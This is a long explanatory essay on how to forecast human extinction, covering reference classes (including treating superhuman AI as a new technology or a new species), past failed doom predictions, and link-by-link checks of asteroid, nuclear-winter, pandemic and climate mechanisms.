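In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of this problem, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. This includes subjectivism, which treats probabilities as credences. If subjectivism allows any credences that are consistent with each other, it doesn't help people choose among them. If it requires credences to fit the statistics, people have to decide which statistics. *Reference class problem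 and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) also concludes that switching to credences doesn't help, because the real question is which objective facts should constrain those credences.

Insurers can partly solve this problem because they make many predictions. If two models give different death rates for thousands of customers, an insurer can wait a year and see which model was wrong about them. A forecast of human extinction is a single prediction, so it can't be checked this way.

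### A new technology or a new species

The choice of reference class can matter a lot when a claim is about a new and more capable kind of agent, usually advanced AI. People build AI, so it is a new technology, but it might also compete with people as a new species would.

No technology has caused human extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff turns that record into a rate with the formula 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of past inventions that people could reasonably have feared would cause extinction. The formula gives 50% when n is zero, and the rate falls as harmless cases accumulate. His figures correspond to counting the same history as about 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%, or as nine broad categories of invention, which gives 5%.

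Species that met a more capable newcomer have fared far worse. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many of the world's large mammals died out as humans spread. Steinhardt gives the losses by region and body weight.

| Group | Species at the start | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrotropics (southern Africa, Arabia) | 136 | 7 | 5% |
| Indomalaya (India, South-East Asia, south China) | 97 | 8 | 8% |
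| Palearctic (most of Eurasia, north Africa) | 96 | 22 | 23% |
| Neotropics (South and Central America) | 93 | 51 | 55% |
| Nearctic (North America) | 86 | 57 | 66% |
| Australasia | 56 | 38 | 68% |
| 10–50 kg | 215 | 23 | 11% |
| 50–150 kg | 113 | 41 | 36% |
| 150–400 kg | 86 | 47 | 55% |
| 400–1,000 kg | 46 | 31 | 67% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 33 | 26 | 79% |

The weight rows total 168 losses among 493 species, or 34%, compared with about 4% expected at the background rate. The table leaves out species under 10 kg, though Steinhardt describes the result as a third of all mammals. Most mammals are small, and more than 6,000 species are alive today, so the 168 losses are less than 3% of the total. Someone could cite the 79% to frighten readers, or the 5% or 3% to reassure them. Humans would belong in the 50–150 kg row.

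Even the regions with small losses lost some large animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* points out that sub-Saharan Africa, which people often describe as having kept its large animals, lost an elephant species, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all 168 extinctions involve the same newcomer, *Homo sapiens*. They are therefore weak evidence about what capable newcomers do in general. Some species, including dogs, cattle and rats, did very well as a result of contact with humans.

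The two classes therefore give something like 5% and 34%. Neither contains the other, and nothing belongs to both. Loui describes a fallback for this situation, which is to draw one case at random from each class, keep only the pairs whose outcomes match, and calculate the share of those pairs that were extinctions. Both cases go extinct in 1.7% of pairs and both survive in 62.7%, so extinctions make up 2.6% of the matching pairs. That is lower than either rate, because the method treats 50% as neutral and counts any lower rate as evidence of survival. It's hard to see why adding a class with a higher extinction rate should lower the estimate, so this method can't replace a judgment about how relevant each class is.

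### What killed the mammals and the Neanderthals

An extinct mammal belongs in the newcomer class only if the newcomer contributed to its extinction. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that humans set off the extinctions in much of the world and that climate change affected their timing, geography and perhaps size. They attributed the losses in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to humans, those in North America mainly to humans, and most of those in Eurasia to climate.

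*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses of mammals weighing at least 10 kg across countries over the past 132,000 years. The severity of extinction closely followed the history of human settlement, with at most a weak link to climate, and only in Eurasia. Other researchers disagree about at least some regions. In 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues used radiocarbon dates from North America and found that large animals declined as temperatures fell, with no consistent link to human population size.

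Humans probably played the larger part overall. The animals had survived earlier ice ages, and the losses came at different times in different places, often after people arrived. But a forecaster who accepts Koch and Barnosky's view of Eurasia should remove most of the 22 losses there from the newcomer class.

How humans drove other species extinct also matters. On the continents, Steinhardt's best guess is that hunting pushed deaths slightly above births in slow-breeding species, which then dwindled over several thousand years. Hunters could keep going when one animal became scarce because they ate many other things. On islands, the rats, dogs and pigs that people brought killed animals that had never faced such predators. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. None of this looks much like a sudden extermination, and a forecast that ended 80 years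 after people arrived would have missed most of the losses on the continents.

The Neanderthals are the closest case to our own, and the least clear. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe. In 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated both populations and could reproduce the disappearance only by making *Homo sapiens* considerably better at exploiting food. Abrupt climate changes had little effect in that model. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that repeated migration out of Africa and chance could eventually have replaced the Neanderthals even if *Homo sapiens* had no advantage. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthals without *Homo sapiens* and found that the starting population was so small that it could die out within 10,000 years through inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and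 random swings in births and deaths.

A simulation of this kind shows that a cause would have been sufficient, but several causes can each be sufficient. The timing suggests that the newcomers played some role, because Neanderthals had already survived hundreds of thousands of years of changing climate. If small numbers were the main cause, though, the Neanderthals belong in the same reference class as the Wrangel Island mammoths, and their extinction is weak evidence about a species of eight billion. Some Neanderthal groups may also have merged with the newcomers instead of dying out, since most people outside Africa get around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

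### How one forecaster weighted the classes

Freitas-Groff collected several classes of this kind to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

| Class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable one | Share that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
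| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Chance of extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

He combined the classes into an overall figure of about 4% using a weighted arithmetic mean, and about 0.03% using a weighted geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The largest numbers dominate an arithmetic mean, while very small numbers have much more influence on a geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

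He set the weights by his own judgement. He started with equal weights, reduced them where two estimates largely repeated each other, and adjusted them where he thought one class was clearly more relevant. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known threats, and far less to everything else. He favoured the species class partly because people who worry about AI already use the analogy, and most of their arguments are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. He calls the work rough and invites readers to change the weights.

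Estimates from a single reference class also depend on large judgements. About 50% of very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divided that figure by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6%, and by 450, the number of primate species, to get 0.1%, because he knew of no other ape or primate that had caused extinctions. Which figure to use depends on whether superhuman AI would affect us as humans affected mammoths or as gorillas affected their neighbours, which is the very question in dispute.

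He also had to choose how fast AI would act. He gave half the weight to the assumption that it would act no faster than a new species, which would mean no extinctions of this kind in 50 years. He gave the other half to the assumption that in those 50 years AI would do as much computation as humans had in their whole history, and cause as much damage.

Critics of this approach call it "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with a different one. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a list at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his own list, only two estimates for extinction within 50 years are above one half. One is based on the 67% of genera of very large animals that disappeared after humans arrived, and the other on the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers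 recalled within 50 years. A recall is nothing like an extinction, so anyone who uses this list to argue for a probability above one half has to rely on the large animals.

### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics often class a confident claim of extinction with past predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, argues for this comparison by tracing popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation back to the First World War. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. After 1945 people expected nuclear explosions to end civilisation, then radioactive fallout, then a "nuclear winter" caused by smoke. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added warnings about pollution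 and resources running out. People then feared that the planet would become too hot to live on, and later they feared AI.

In Landau-Taylor's account, these fears develop similarly. Specialists describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound on its own assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using much weaker assumptions. Journalists, activists and novelists spread this scenario without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though nobody has formally refuted the claims.

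One objection is that people choose the examples. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that AI must be safe because people once feared coffee. If someone looks for false alarms, finding one shows only that at least one exists. People have also worried too little about many dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. The sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could. He admits that his own side also picks its examples when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

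Another problem is deciding which predictions failed. The blogger algon33 argues that many famous false alarms were partly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise. The warnings correctly predicted the direction of change but not its size. That is a fair defence of the people who gave them, but it doesn't support a prediction of extinction, which is entirely a claim about size.

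Some of Palladium's cases haven't been properly tested. Baldwin's was, because the war came and European civilisation survived it. But predictions about the effects of a large nuclear war remain untested because there hasn't been one, and some climate scientists still expect that it would starve billions. Governments also acted on some of the warnings. Palladium itself credits new equipment, which most rich countries made compulsory in the 1970s, with solving much of the pollution problem.

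Few of the predictions were about extinction. Alexander notes that the people who feared overpopulation expected a great many deaths but not everyone's, and that mass deaths on that scale have happened. A correct prediction of human extinction would have left nobody to record it, so no list that people can read could include one.

This last objection, like the anthropic shadow, is weaker than it looks because our being alive is probably evidence in its own right. Palladium's account covers about eight fears from before AI. If each had had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all eight would have been one in 100 million. But the list is too short to show that such predictions are nearly always wrong. Even if each had a 25% chance of coming true, all eight would fail about one time in ten. If we leave out the three nuclear cases and global warming because nobody has tested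 them yet, four remain, and each could have a 44% chance of coming true for the same one-in-ten chance that all fail.

A forecaster can also avoid the selection effect by checking the same people's milder predictions. If the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb* had arrived on schedule, billions of people would have survived to observe them. Predicted dates, early stages and death tolls well short of 100% can be checked for the same reason. The more of these someone's theory predicted correctly, the more seriously their claims about what comes next deserve to be taken.

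The record is mainly useful for showing how little a person's confidence proves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hazard that would kill everyone has a 90% chance of attracting confident public predictions of doom, and a frightening but survivable one has a 30% chance. The Bayes factor is then 3, so hearing such a prediction should raise a credence of 0.1% to about 0.3%. The record also shows a weak point to look for, the step from "this would kill everyone if it went far enough" to "this will kill everyone soon". Palladium asks readers to consider the next prediction, but to accept it only if its argument covers every step.

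### Rules for using several classes

A critic might tell the columnist that, on the outside view, ocean seeding is very unlikely to kill everyone, but this could mean several things. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, or just feeling that a claim sounds too strange. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method. He would also keep "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and call anything looser an analogy, which would make most of the classes in this debate analogies.

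His complaint matters because reference classes have earned a better reputation than the other methods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial in which an hour's training that covered base rates, probability and common biases improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of base rates, and it used political and economic questions that mostly resolved within a year.

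A few rules make it harder to pick a reference class because it gives the answer you want. The most useful is to list the candidate classes before looking up their rates. For ocean seeding, the list might include new technologies that people feared, scientific trials that added iron to the sea, periods when wind carried unusual amounts of iron-rich dust to the oceans, and ancient episodes in which the seas lost much of their oxygen.

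The forecaster should then match cases by what causes the outcome, whatever their label. In a study of islands that Freitas-Groff cites, each additional species of mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while additional plant-eating mammals did not raise it. The class "introduced mammals" is easy to count but mixes animals that eat birds with animals that don't. Similarly, "new technologies" groups ocean seeding with television. Ice-age dust is a closer match to ocean seeding, since both at least involve iron reaching plankton.

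The forecast should include the full range of estimates from the reference classes and the reason for each weight. Scientists have run about a dozen trials that each added a few tonnes of iron to the ocean, and nobody died. During the last ice age, the wind carried several times as much dust to the Southern Ocean as it does now, and humans survived. The worst loss of oxygen, about 252 million years ago, accompanied the extinction of most marine species. A columnist who is 95% sure of extinction is relying heavily on that last class, while a critic who puts the chance near zero is relying on the first two.

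Each can then object to the other's choice. The columnist can point out that only a small part of the iron in dust dissolves, whereas ships would spread a form that plankton can use, and that a trial with a few tonnes shows little about a million. The critic can reply that the ancient loss of oxygen came with vast volcanic eruptions and lasted for thousands of years, which ten years of shipping could hardly match. Their search for a base rate has become an argument about a mechanism, namely how iron, plankton and oxygen affect each other.

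When nobody can test similarity directly, choosing a reference class requires causal knowledge. An insurer doesn't need to know why smokers die younger, because data on thousands of deaths show that smoking affects the risk. Statistics can also help with other species, since fossils show that those with small ranges die out sooner. But there are no past extinctions of humanity to compare, so we have to use causal knowledge to decide which features of a case matter. People rely on such knowledge just as much when they call AI "just another technology" as when they call it a new species.

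Choosing between reference classes can require quite little knowledge of the mechanism. An ecologist can separate predators from grazers without knowing how the last bird on an island will die. Likewise, the columnist would need to name a feature that ocean seeding shares with events that have killed whole species on land, and explain why that feature made those events deadly.

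## Testing whether a proposed mechanism could kill everyone

The columnist's chain of events, from dead seas to famine and war, could kill a great many people. A forecaster can see how far it falls short of extinction by estimating how many of the world's 8.2 billion people would survive.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
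| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

In the bottom row, one person in 1.6 million survives, which is five or six people in London. About 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica, about 3,500 live in the Falkland Islands and about 4,000 live on Saint Helena. A hazard that killed everyone else on Earth would still leave about 8,500 people alive, more than the 5,000 threshold.

The death tolls in the lower rows also require different causes from those in the upper rows. A famine first kills people who can neither grow food nor buy it, and an epidemic first kills people who meet many strangers. The people still alive after 99% have died are mostly those the hazard is least able to kill. So a good argument that something could kill 90% of humanity is only weak evidence that it could kill the other 10%.

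### Six questions for a mechanism

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues represent this whole difficulty with a single probability, e, that a global catastrophe kills the survivors. A mechanism's weak point is easier to find with more detailed questions, such as these for ocean seeding.

- What starts it? Somebody has to pay for the ships and keep them at sea for ten years.
- How does it reach every inhabited place? The air holds far too much oxygen for rotting plankton to suffocate the herders in Mongolia.
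- What kills people who are isolated or prepared, such as submarine crews, island farmers and families with a cellar full of food?
- How long does it last? Harm that ends after 18 months will miss anyone with two years' supplies.
- Why don't people respond? The obvious response here is to stop spreading iron.
- Why don't the survivors recover? A few thousand people might rebuild unless something goes on killing them or prevents them from having children.

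A hazard that would destroy the whole planet, such as vacuum decay, settles nearly all these questions at once. For other hazards, a claim of near-certain extinction needs a strong answer to every question.

### A 10 km asteroid

An asteroid about 10 km across struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago, and about three-quarters of species died out. An asteroid impact is the best-supported natural mechanism for human extinction, because one has already driven other animals extinct.

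Recent research from Purdue University suggests that the first few hours after the asteroid impact were worse than scientists had thought (Zhang, 2026, *小行星撞击形成的尘埃终结恐龙时代？*, roughly "Did asteroid dust end the age of the dinosaurs?"). The impact vaporised rock, some of which condensed into droplets a quarter of a millimetre wide that heated the air as they fell back to Earth. Much finer dust trapped that heat and returned it to the ground. The heat at the surface was about 3.5 times as intense as previously estimated, enough to set fire to grass and pine needles. This heat may have killed exposed animals within hours (Waldek, 2026, *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms*). The dust then blocked sunlight for years or even decades.

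This mechanism reaches every inhabited place, and the darkness could outlast almost any store of food. But the heat was brief, and animals that could burrow or dive were more likely to survive it. People could shelter in mines, basements and railway tunnels. Hardly any land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived the real impact, probably because they couldn't hide and needed a lot of food. People are large too, but they can dig shelters and store grain.

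The weakest link is therefore the death of people who have taken shelter and can feed themselves without sunlight, and experts disagree about it. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord thinks humanity might survive a 10 km impact but considers the extinction risk high, while Jean-Marc Salotti expects some populations to survive. The impact itself is also unlikely, because such impacts are extremely rare and astronomers have already worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids wider than 1 km. With years of warning, people could try to deflect the asteroid, or at least stock shelters. A forecaster could reasonably give extinction a probability of 30% or even 60% if such an asteroid hit without warning, and still give extinction from such an impact a tiny probability this century.

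### Nuclear winter

Smoke from burning cities could darken the sky in a similar way. Firestorms would lift soot above the weather, where rain can't wash it out, and the resulting cold would ruin harvests for years. An older fear was that fallout would poison the whole world. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, thinks explosions would kill about ten times as many people as fallout, and that the collapse of farming could kill ten times as many as the explosions, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026).

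The best-known recent estimate, by Xia and colleagues in 2022, is that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. It assumes 4,400 explosions over urban targets in seven countries, which put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Farmland cools by almost 15 °C at worst, and the cold lasts more than a decade. Harvests of the main crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The explosions kill 360 million people, and by the end of the second year 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries covered have nothing to eat.

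About a billion people are still alive at that point, more than 10,000 times the 80,000 survivors at which Rodriguez's danger zone begins.

The death toll depends heavily on who gets the food. The calculation assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives everyone else nothing. Equal sharing would kill more people, because the ration in most countries would be too small to keep anybody alive. North Korea loses the largest share of its food in the model, 99.9%. If the whole world lost that much, the remaining food could still feed roughly 8 million people if they didn't share it.

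In the model, Australian wheat does comparatively well, and New Zealand suffers less than most places. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter even if all its foreign trade stopped. For the same 150-million-tonne case, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs balanced diets from foods that people could still produce, but warns that nobody knows how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive. The estimate of 5 billion deaths doesn't account for such foods or any switch to hardier crops, which would lower the toll. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it.

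Scientists disagree about whether soot from a nuclear war would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where the weather removed it fairly quickly. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team placed 5 million tonnes of soot higher up, the simulated climate cooled about as much as earlier studies had predicted. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the effects of soot at high altitude. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

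These results contradict the estimate of 5 billion deaths less directly than they seem to, because Reisner and colleagues modelled a much smaller war. Loyalties may also affect the debate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian government scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. That is a reason to examine both sides' assumptions, but it doesn't show which side is right about smoke. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

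The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, covers the whole chain from explosions to hunger. It finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. It also suggests that a large war might involve about 2,000 warheads, since countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. The estimate of 5 billion deaths assumes more than twice as many warheads.

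The dispute over soot from nuclear war matters greatly for estimating the risk of a global catastrophe, but much less for estimating the risk of extinction. Even if the pessimists are right, the mechanism is poor at killing isolated groups, because it leaves people alive in the southern hemisphere and wherever someone controls enough food. Toon's highest death estimates approach the world's population, but 8 billion deaths would still leave 200 million survivors. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave people much less able to deal with other threats.

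### Natural disease

Disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008, according to a study cited in *Extinction of the human species*. To estimate the chance that a new disease will wipe out its host, a forecaster needs the share of diseases that have wiped out a species, not the share of extinctions that involved disease. The share of diseases must be far smaller, since nearly every species carries diseases and few species die out in any century. Even in the recorded cases, disease was only a contributing factor, often alongside others such as habitat loss.

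To cause human extinction, a disease has to infect nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infects. If it infects 95% of people and kills 90% of those, 1.2 billion survive. If both figures are 99%, 163 million survive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, each figure would have to be above 99.9999%. Natural infections fall well short, because people differ in their immunity and some have little contact with outsiders. People also respond by staying at home and closing borders. As deaths mount, the disease runs out of hosts.

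So reach and lethality are both weak points in the argument that a natural pandemic could kill everyone. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic alone could plausibly cause human extinction, but he thinks a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other causes.

The record of natural disease sets no firm limit on what people might engineer. Expert judgements of the risk from engineered diseases range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century, and there is too little evidence to tell which is more accurate.

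### Climate change

Heat can kill directly. When air is hot and humid enough, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that about 7 °C of global warming would bring such conditions to some regions, and that 11 or 12 °C would bring them to the places where most people now live. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but people could still live at high latitudes and on high ground.

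Warming of that size is also unlikely this century. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 assessment projected about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. But in one model mentioned in *Extinction of the human species*, a type of low cloud breaks up at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times today's level, which adds another 8 °C. The researchers call this very uncertain.

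The strongest case for taking such outcomes seriously is "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp (who compiled the dataset of fallen states) and colleagues. They argued that researchers had left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". They worried less about heat killing everyone directly than about it worsening famine, war and disease at the same time. In a published reply, Matthew Burgess and colleagues agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study, but thought that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Kemp and his colleagues could answer that even moderate emissions would cause extreme warming if the climate were unusually sensitive.

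Both sides could be right, since there can be too many studies of unlikely emissions scenarios and too few of how societies break down. But neither position supports a confident forecast of extinction. Calling for research into a possibility doesn't show that it is probable.

Later work has concentrated on those breakdowns, including how trade and finance could amplify a climate shock, but still hasn't shown how climate change could kill the last survivors. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that its direct risk of extinction is very low. Climate change is weakest on reach, because it leaves some inhabited regions habitable. It is also slow enough for people to move and change what they grow, although many poor people won't have the means.

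### A claim of inevitable ruin, checked link by link

In 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published a paper called "Deep Adaptation". Reviewers at an academic journal had asked for major changes, and he released it through his university instead. Bendell wrote that he interpreted the evidence as indicating "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". The paper became very popular, and some readers came away believing that everyone would soon die, though Bendell had claimed certainty only for the collapse of societies.

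He argued that climate feedbacks, especially melting Arctic ice and methane release, had probably pushed warming beyond human control. Harvests would then fail in many places, and societies would soon collapse as a result.

In 2020 the researchers Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt published a critique arguing that Bendell had confused feedbacks that add to warming with feedbacks that would make it unstoppable. Less sea ice, for example, means a darker ocean that absorbs more heat, but the extra warming is limited. They also found little support for a sudden, enormous release of Arctic methane. The IPCC has since judged it very unlikely that methane frozen under the seabed and in deep permafrost will noticeably change the course of warming this century. Bendell had also offered hardly any evidence for the last link, that failed harvests must bring down societies everywhere.

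A chain of three links supports 95% confidence only if the links have an average probability of about 98%. If one link has a probability of 50%, the whole chain can't exceed 50%. The critics therefore only had to show that one link was doubtful, not that it was impossible, and they did so for at least two.

Bendell revised the paper that year. The abstract had described near-term collapse as inevitable, and in the new version he said that he believed it was inevitable. The change matters to a forecaster because the abstract now reports one person's belief rather than a supposed finding. The critique leaves open the possibility that climate change will bring down some societies in another way, and its authors considered climate change a grave danger.

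### Details that make a story more convincing

Checking links protects against the bias the analysts showed over the invasion of Poland, when added detail made a story seem more probable. For a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000. The typical answers were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake. The second figure should have been lower, since every flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake made it easier to imagine how so many people could drown.

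This is the conjunction fallacy, and it also affects stories about extinction. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 4% chance of a famine that kills a billion people by 2100. A novelist then describes a drought that starts a border war, which sets cities on fire, and the smoke causes the famine. If the drought has a 50% chance, the war a 4% chance given the drought, the fires a 40% chance given the war, and the famine a 30% chance given the fires, the whole story has a probability of 0.24%. Yet the novel could easily worry readers more than the forecast would.

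A forecaster can still reasonably raise the 4% after reading the novel. If they had never considered smoke, the total should go up by about 0.24 percentage points, and perhaps by more if the story brings similar routes to mind. The mistake is to judge the total by how vivid one route is. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the total first and checking that no single story's probability exceeds it.

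### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". They divide an event into many stages, give each a cautious-sounding probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. With each stage at about 50%, Trump's chance came to roughly 2%, but he won the nomination the following year.

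One surprising result can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, but the method was flawed because each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has passed five difficult stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so the chance of passing the sixth should be well above 50%. People also tend to avoid figures such as 97%, even for steps that are nearly certain. Over ten stages, using 95% for each instead of 80% raises the final probability from 11% to 60%.

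A forecaster who answers the six questions for a mechanism can fall into this trap. If a 10 km asteroid has hit without warning, the first question no longer matters, and a sceptic who gives 30% to each of the other five gets 0.24%. Someone who thinks harder about this hazard might give a 99% chance that its effects reach everywhere and a 50% chance that they kill prepared groups. If those groups have died, the effects almost certainly lasted long enough, say 98%. The failure of any response and the failure of recovery might then get 90% each. The product is 39%, about 160 times the sceptic's figure. These numbers are invented, but the gap comes mostly from a real overlap between the questions. A long winter is a large part of what would kill people in shelters, so someone who lowers the estimate once for how long the effects last and again for whether they kill prepared groups has counted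 the same doubt twice.

Multiplying probabilities also gives people many chances to adjust the answer. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the same risk that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. They also describe an estimate of the risk of nuclear war that multiplied four probabilities, and whose author openly chose his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist". If each probability is kept low for that reason, the product can be far too low.

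Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the correct answer, even if it is tiny, when every stage is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened. Estimating the probability of the outcome directly is a useful check. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 0.2%, at least one of them needs revision.

### Refuting one route

The stages in a chain may also be unnecessary, because there may be ways around them. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to extinction, each with a 1% chance. The total is about 18%. Refuting one route reduces the total to about 17%, and refuting twelve still leaves about 8%. But if one route accounted for 15 of the 18 percentage points, refuting it would remove most of the risk. So it matters whether a critic has refuted the main route or just one that someone happened to describe.

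If Reisner and colleagues are right about soot, and their findings also hold for larger wars, the main route from nuclear war to worldwide famine becomes much less likely. Even without soot, a nuclear war could plausibly kill a very large number of people in other ways. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices, knock out water and power systems and overwhelm governments far from the explosions.

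Critics can lower the total probability of extinction more by disputing a step that many routes share. An asteroid, a nuclear winter and a giant eruption would each cause extinction only if even people living on stored food or cold-tolerant crops starved. If better evidence about those people halved the probability of each of the 20 routes, the total would fall from 18% to about 10%. Research on whether isolated groups would survive is therefore more valuable than research on the details of any one disaster. A forecaster can also reasonably doubt a mechanism that nobody has specified yet, because most new mechanisms would have to kill the same groups.

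### Hazards that kill everyone only together

The routes may not be independent, and hazards that would each leave survivors might together leave none. If three disasters each kill at random, their survival rates multiply. A famine that spares 1% of people, a disease that spares 1% and a war that spares 0.5% would together reduce 8.2 billion people to 4,100, below the 5,000 threshold. But each of these disasters would have to be far worse than anything in recorded history.

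Real disasters don't kill at random, so the combined effect of two disasters depends on whether they spare the same people. Suppose a long darkness would kill everyone except 200,000 people in shelters with ten years of food. A separate war would destroy every shelter and large food store and kill most of the population, but spare 20 million farmers and foragers in remote places. Neither would cause extinction alone, but together they would kill everyone, because the war would destroy the shelters and the darkness would starve the farmers and foragers. If both disasters spared the same remote islanders, the second would add hardly any risk.

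Two such disasters are unlikely to coincide by chance. If each independently has a 1% chance of happening in a century, the chance that both happen in the same decade is about 1 in 100,000. But if the darkness has a 30% chance of causing the war, as desperate people fight over the remaining food, the chance of both is at least 0.3%, or 300 times higher. Someone who proposes a combined route therefore needs to explain why one disaster would cause the other.

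Some links of this kind are well supported. Nuclear smoke would damage the ozone layer as well as darken the sky. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that sunburn would become markedly more likely in the years of peak exposure and estimates extra deaths from skin cancer, but these harms wouldn't kill all the survivors. Mass extinctions offer stronger examples. The dinosaurs' asteroid hit a world already under stress from vast volcanic eruptions, and the extinction 252 million years ago involved warming, acidic seas and a loss of oxygen. However, some of those stresses lasted thousands of years, so they don't support a prediction of human extinction by 2100.

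*Extinction of the human species* considers combinations of disasters more plausible than most single causes but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" for them. A forecaster will underestimate the risk from combinations by multiplying the separate risks, and overestimate it by simply assuming that disasters make each other worse. The columnist's famine, war and epidemic could well cause each other, but none of them easily kills people who live in remote places and grow their own food.

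## Judging arguments for extinction that name no cause

The columnist might stop defending the famine and the war as causes of extinction and reply that people have often been right about something long before they could explain it. This is a serious reply, with good examples in the history of science.

### Right before anyone knew why

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics. About 10% of mothers died in the clinic staffed by doctors and medical students, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the clinic staffed by midwives. The clinics took in patients on alternate days, so differences between the women were unlikely to explain the gap. Both clinics also had the same city air, which many doctors blamed for the disease.

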